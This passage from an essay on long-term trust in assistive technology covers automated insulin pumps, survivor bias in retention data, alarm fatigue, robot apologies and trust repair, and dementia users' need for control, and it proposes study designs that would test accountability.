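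Some designers also doubt that people need to understand these systems. Fries agreed that most people couldn't follow the Arkansas algorithm, but compared it to his washing machine, which isn't simple either. However, anyone can see whether a washing machine has cleaned their clothes, and can buy another if it hasn't. Dobbs could see that she had lost 24 hours of help a week, but she couldn't tell whether the software had made a mistake or choose a different formula.

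The lack of standards justifies delaying a detailed certification scheme, but Ruth should still have some protection in the meantime. A company that advertises medicine reminders already has to store her schedule and what she says about it, at least briefly. It would cost little more to keep that record for a few months, let her have a copy, and give her the phone number of someone who can correct the schedule. Lawmakers could apply these duties to any product that offers medicine reminders, whether the company calls it a medical device or a speaker.

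## Whether trust lasts over months of use

A user's trust in an assistive system can change a lot after the first week. Errors reduce it, as when blind people stopped delegating whole types of task to a computer-use agent after repeated failures. Familiarity can increase trust, or lead people to stop checking. Choudhry, Mshvelidze and colleagues (2026) note in *Motivations, Barriers, and the Potential of AI in Physical Activity Apps* that people often abandon mobile health devices when the novelty wears off. The user's health may also change, and someone who could hear an alarm and reach a button may be unable to do either within a year.

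Studies can miss changes in trust because people who lose trust in a device tend to stop using it. Suppose 100 people rate their trust in a device from 1 to 7. If 80 of them choose 5 and 20 choose 2, the average is 4.4. If those 20 then give up the device and researchers survey only the remaining users, the average rises to 5.0, even though nobody's trust has increased.

Automated insulin delivery is the best case for studying long-term trust because many people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, depend on it day and night. Errors can also be dangerous, since too much insulin can lower a person's blood glucose so far that they need someone else's help.

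### How the pump decides

*What training and support do people need to make optimal use* (Lawton, Kyle and colleagues, 2025) describes Control-IQ, a system in which a sensor sends glucose readings to a program on an insulin pump. The program predicts the wearer's glucose 30 minutes ahead and can adjust the background flow of insulin every five minutes.

| Predicted glucose (mmol/L) | What the pump does |
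|---|---|
| Above 10.0 | Gives a correction dose, at most once an hour |
| 8.9 to 10.0 | Increases background insulin |
| 6.3 to 8.9 | Follows the wearer's usual settings |
| 3.9 to 6.3 | Reduces background insulin |
| Below 3.9 | Stops insulin |

The wearer must still tell the system about meals. They can see their glucose level, graphs of past readings, and an indicator of what the program is doing. The pump also alerts them with a sound or vibration when it predicts high or low glucose or loses contact with the sensor.

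Wearers can override the program by giving themselves an extra dose, changing the settings, or going back to manual dosing. They can also change the glucose target by choosing exercise mode, which aims for 7.9 to 8.9 mmol/L, or sleep mode, which aims for 6.3 to 6.7 mmol/L and gives no correction doses. But an override affects only future insulin. Control-IQ assumes a dose keeps working for five hours, so a wearer who stops the pump after too large a dose may still need to eat sugar.

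People who wear an automated insulin delivery system sometimes have to step in because the program doesn't deliver enough insulin. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* explains that built-in safety limits can leave glucose too high during an illness or after a fatty meal.

### How many people keep using it

Liarakos, Crabtree and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid closed-loop therapy in adults with type 1 diabetes in England*, followed adults who started automated delivery in a health service pilot. After a median of 12 months, 420 of the 435 people with follow-up data were still using it, or 97%. But another 53 people had started and had no follow-up data. A fairer figure is a range:

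lowest possible share = known users ÷ everyone who started

highest possible share = (known users + people unaccounted for) ÷ everyone who started

The same calculation works for *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, which followed users of the open-source system Loop for six months.

| | English pilot | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 488 | 558 |
| Known to be using it, or still sending data | 420 | 481 |
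| Known to have stopped | 15 | 15 |
| Unaccounted for | 53 | 62 |
| Possible share still using it | 86% to 97% | 86% to 97% |

Even 86% is high for a device that people wear all day. The satisfaction figures need more caution. In the English pilot, 361 of 382 people said the system had improved their quality of life, but the analysis covered only those who had kept using it, and those 361 are 74% of everyone who started. The pilot also took place at clinics with the most experience of insulin pumps, so people elsewhere might have had less help.

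Liarakos and colleagues had too little information to say why the 15 people stopped. *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* gives reasons for nine people, from a group of roughly 100, who stopped using the Omnipod 5 system within a year. Three preferred not to use it, and two had safety concerns related to user error. The others had connection problems, a skin reaction or a pregnancy, or moved abroad, which suggests that people can stop using a system they still trust.

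Earlier systems did much worse. According to *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2022), up to a third of users of a first-generation system stopped using its automatic mode within three to six months. Their reasons included technical frustrations, unexpectedly hard work and disappointment with the results. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, by Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues (2022), ten of 71 children stopped, and time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months, so a four-week trial would have missed most of the decline.

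The automation kept switching itself off, which was a well-documented weakness. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* reports that this early system left automatic mode an average of 5.8 times per child per week, sometimes because of prolonged high glucose. Families therefore had to take over at some of the times when they most needed help.

By contrast, Control-IQ stops automating only if it loses the sensor's signal for at least 20 minutes, and it restarts by itself. *Real-World Patient-Reported Outcomes and Glycemic Results with Initiation of Control-IQ Technology* reports that automation was active 96% of the time and that users trusted the system highly. But because the pump restarts automation by default, the 96% reflects that default as well as users' trust.

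### Learning when to leave it alone

Lawton, Blackburn and colleagues (2019), in *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, interviewed 24 adults, teenagers and parents before they or their children used an automated system and again three months later. Most checked it closely for the first several weeks. One adult looked at the graphs about every five minutes in the first week. Trust grew as people saw the system make sensible decisions and respond faster than they could.

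Some people overrode the system when they thought it was too slow, and later decided that their corrections had stopped it from learning what they needed. Others trusted it only once they knew that it based its doses on the previous few days. One parent said, "The more I understood it, the more I could work with it." She had been alarmed by her son's low glucose during the school holidays, when his routine changed, but she interfered less once she knew why the system was slow to adjust.

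This is encouraging evidence for explanations, because understanding seems to have changed what people did as well as how they felt. *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes* describes a similar early period of checking and overriding, and some of the mistrust arose because people didn't understand how the program made decisions. But in both studies people gained experience and understanding at the same time, so the interviews can't separate their effects.

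People sometimes override a system out of habit rather than distrust. Lawton, Kyle and colleagues interviewed 22 adults who had used Control-IQ for six to 12 months. One said they "really did fight the machine for a good couple of months", but others gave themselves extra insulin because they were used to doing it by hand after decades of practice. Researchers who counted these doses as a lack of trust would partly be measuring how long someone had lived with diabetes.

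Over a longer period, people may do too little themselves. *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* reports on a 48-month trial in which the typical number of meal doses fell from 5.5 to 3.7 a day, probably in part because young people missed some. Their glucose also rose slightly more after the meals they did announce. They may have learned that the pump would make up for a forgotten dose, although teenagers' habits change over four years anyway. Researchers who measure trust with a questionnaire could miss this problem or even count it as a success.

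People also find workarounds when designers leave out an override. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a statement of expert opinion, describes a pump feature that reduces a mealtime insulin dose when it predicts low glucose. Users cannot switch it off, so the experts suggest entering 10% to 70% more carbohydrate than the woman plans to eat, which makes the pump give a larger dose.

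This may be medically sound, but it puts false information in the event record. If her glucose later fell dangerously low, an investigator would see a larger meal recorded than the one she ate, and might conclude that she had miscounted. A button for requesting a larger dose, with the reason stored beside it, would give her the same control and keep the record accurate.

### When people stop listening to alarms

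Alarms warn wearers of a possible problem while there is still time to act. In *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026) surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes. Among people with automated systems, 49% had alarms several times a day, compared with 32% of those who used only a glucose sensor. About 36% of the automated group often or always ignored alarms, compared with 20% of the sensor-only group.

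Most people with automated insulin systems still found the alarms helpful. Ignoring an alarm may be reasonable if the pump is already dealing with the problem, but the habit is dangerous when the insulin tube is blocked. A designer could reserve the loudest sound for faults that only the wearer can fix.

Only 18% of the people invited to the survey responded. They answered once, so the survey can't show whether they had gradually stopped paying attention to alarms. It also leaves out anyone who had given up diabetes technology altogether because of the alarms. One of the Control-IQ users counted 35 alarms in a day and was "ready to put it in the bin". *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring* found that 25 children using glucose sensors without automated dosing stopped using them over two years, seven of them because of too many alarms.

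### Older people who use the pumps

Older people do well with automated insulin delivery in trials. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) reviews the AIDE-T1D trial, in which 82 people aged 65 to 86 used each of three systems for 12 weeks. The first automatically raised and lowered insulin, the second only paused it when low glucose was likely, and the third did neither. The first system reduced the time people spent with low glucose to about 23 minutes a day, compared with about 37 on the third.

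Participants could then choose which system to keep. The share who chose the one that did the most by itself is 91% in the review's text but 100% in its table. Either figure is good evidence that older people will accept a system with a lot of autonomy, because the participants had lived with the alternatives for months rather than judging a storyboard.

A 16-week trial with 37 people aged 60 or over is one of the few to measure trust more than once. Participants' trust in glucose monitoring improved, but this is different from trusting a program to choose the dose. According to *Ageing well with diabetes*, the researchers did not screen for problems with dexterity, sight, hearing or cognition, so the trial provides little evidence of how those problems affect trust.

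Larger studies have other gaps. Galeano and colleagues describe good glucose results in 8,542 users aged 65 or over, but the data come from CareLink, the data platform of the pump's maker, Medtronic. The data cover people who were using the pump, not everyone who had tried it. *Insulin delivery characteristics and glycemic control in older adults* warns that many older users rely heavily on a younger spouse or another caregiver. In these cases, steady use may reflect the caregiver's trust and skill more than the wearer's.

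*Missed opportunities for risk reduction* reports that diabetes device use in two patient registries was lowest among people over 80. Some may not want a pump, but Galeano and colleagues also list failing sight and hearing, memory problems, and care-home staff who lack training as possible reasons. Someone who moves into a care home could lose a system they have trusted for years because nobody there knows how to use it.

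### Repairing trust after an error

Suppose Ruth's assistant again mistakes her remark about tea for a report that she has taken her heart tablet. The company could have the assistant apologise, explain that it misunderstood the remark, correct the record and remind her to take the tablet, or visibly change its behaviour by asking "Have you taken it yet?" the next time she says something similar. Only the correction with a reminder and the change in behaviour make her safer, though the explanation may help her phrase things more clearly.

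In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested how a robot's apology affects trust. Thirty students each spent one session with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks and counted the bricks in a store. After a success, the robot showed a happy face. After a planned failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Before the tasks, the students' trust averaged 65.3 out of 100.

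| Average trust (0 to 100) | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

The researchers measured repair as the share of lost trust that came back:

repair = (trust after apology − trust after failure) ÷ (trust after success − trust after failure)

This gives 44% for fetching and 38% for counting. But every student received the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it. The students' more detailed answers suggest that the apology did more to make the robot seem friendly again than to make it seem competent.

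That reaction was sensible, because the robot had given no evidence that it would do better next time. An apology that restored trust completely would be dangerous, since users would go back to relying on a robot with the same fault. Until the company fixes the fault, the robot should at least warn people about it. Naderi and colleagues call such warnings "trust dampening", and they can be as useful as trust repair.

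Patterns of trust differed by age. Students aged 18 to 24 reacted most sharply to success and failure, and their recovery of trust soon faded. Those aged 25 to 30 regained trust most durably, while those over 30 gained less trust after successes but still lost a lot after failures. Each group had only eight to 12 people, and results for people over 30 are very weak evidence about people of 80.

Users may also keep trusting a faulty system because they blame themselves. Naderi and colleagues cite an experiment in which construction workers who blamed themselves for failures kept more trust in the robot than those who blamed it. Blind people who blame their own photographs for an app's errors may react the same way, so an honest explanation of an error might need to lower their trust in the app and raise their trust in themselves.

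A visible improvement is harder to test because it requires a better product. *User experiences during the transition to calibration-free sensors with remote monitoring* comes close to such a test. People who switched to a new sensor for their insulin system had fewer alarms and reported high trust in it. The maker had removed a cause of the annoyance rather than apologising for it, but the study relied on users' accounts and can't show how much of their trust came from that change.

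### Feeling in control with mild dementia

For a person with dementia, trust has to last as both the person and the machine change. Palmdorf, Gruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting assistive technologies for the support and care of people*, spoke to 38 people in Germany between 2018 and 2020. Thirteen had mild dementia, and the others were partners, relatives or friends. None had used technology designed for dementia, so they discussed whether they would adopt it, not whether they had come to trust it.

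Above all, they wanted to keep their independence and decide things for themselves. They said they would need to feel in control of a device, find it easy to use, and know where their data went. One person with dementia said it would be frightening if a voice suddenly came from a clock, even if it said everything was all right. Another expected to forget how to operate a device unless they used it constantly.

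A familiar device with few functions would help with both problems. Software updates could undo that benefit, because a new menu that most people learn in a day may leave some users unable to use the device alone. A company could let those users keep the old controls and still install security fixes.

Participants also wanted to try devices without obligation. One had downloaded a memory-training app with a seven-day free trial and worried about how to cancel before the paid contract began. Being able to cancel a subscription is also a form of control. A long trial would show whether someone still understood the device after the person who set it up had left.

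As their memory got worse, people with dementia had handed over more responsibility for the technology they already owned, mostly to their partners. One relative already had to "think for two people" and thought watching a robot as well would be too much. Researchers who return after a year should therefore ask who now operates the system. If the partner answers the second questionnaire, a stable trust score could hide that the person with dementia has lost control of the system.

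### What the longer studies compared

Most of these studies compared an automated system with a less automated one, or simply followed its users.

| Study | Length | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE-T1D | 12 weeks on each system | How much the pump did automatically |
| Trial with people aged 60 or over | 16 weeks on each system | Whether the pump adjusted doses automatically |
| Liarakos and colleagues | 6 to 38 months | Nothing; they observed users |
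| Lawton, Blackburn and colleagues | 3 months | Nothing among the people interviewed |
| Lawton, Kyle and colleagues | 6 to 12 months | Nothing; they interviewed users |
| Robot arm for people with spinal cord injuries | 3 weeks | Manual or autonomous control |

None of these studies varied the explanations while keeping everything else the same, and none isolated accountability. The robot-arm study changed who steered, which is related to override, but it did not compare people who could take over from the autonomous arm with people who couldn't.

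Research nurses' support for Control-IQ users is the closest these studies come to accountability. The nurses read the pump's records, worked out why someone's glucose was too high or low, and advised on changes to the settings. Many participants thought they would have struggled without this help, and one said they might have "sort of given up". But everyone in the study could get it, so nobody knows how many would have stopped using the system without it.

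Researchers could test whether responding to fault reports helps trust last by giving everyone the same pump and training, then randomly assigning half of them a named person who must investigate each reported fault and reply within a week. After a year, they would compare how many people in each group had stopped using the pump, how often people ignored serious alarms, and whether the same faults kept recurring. They would have to count everyone who started, including people who no longer answered the phone.
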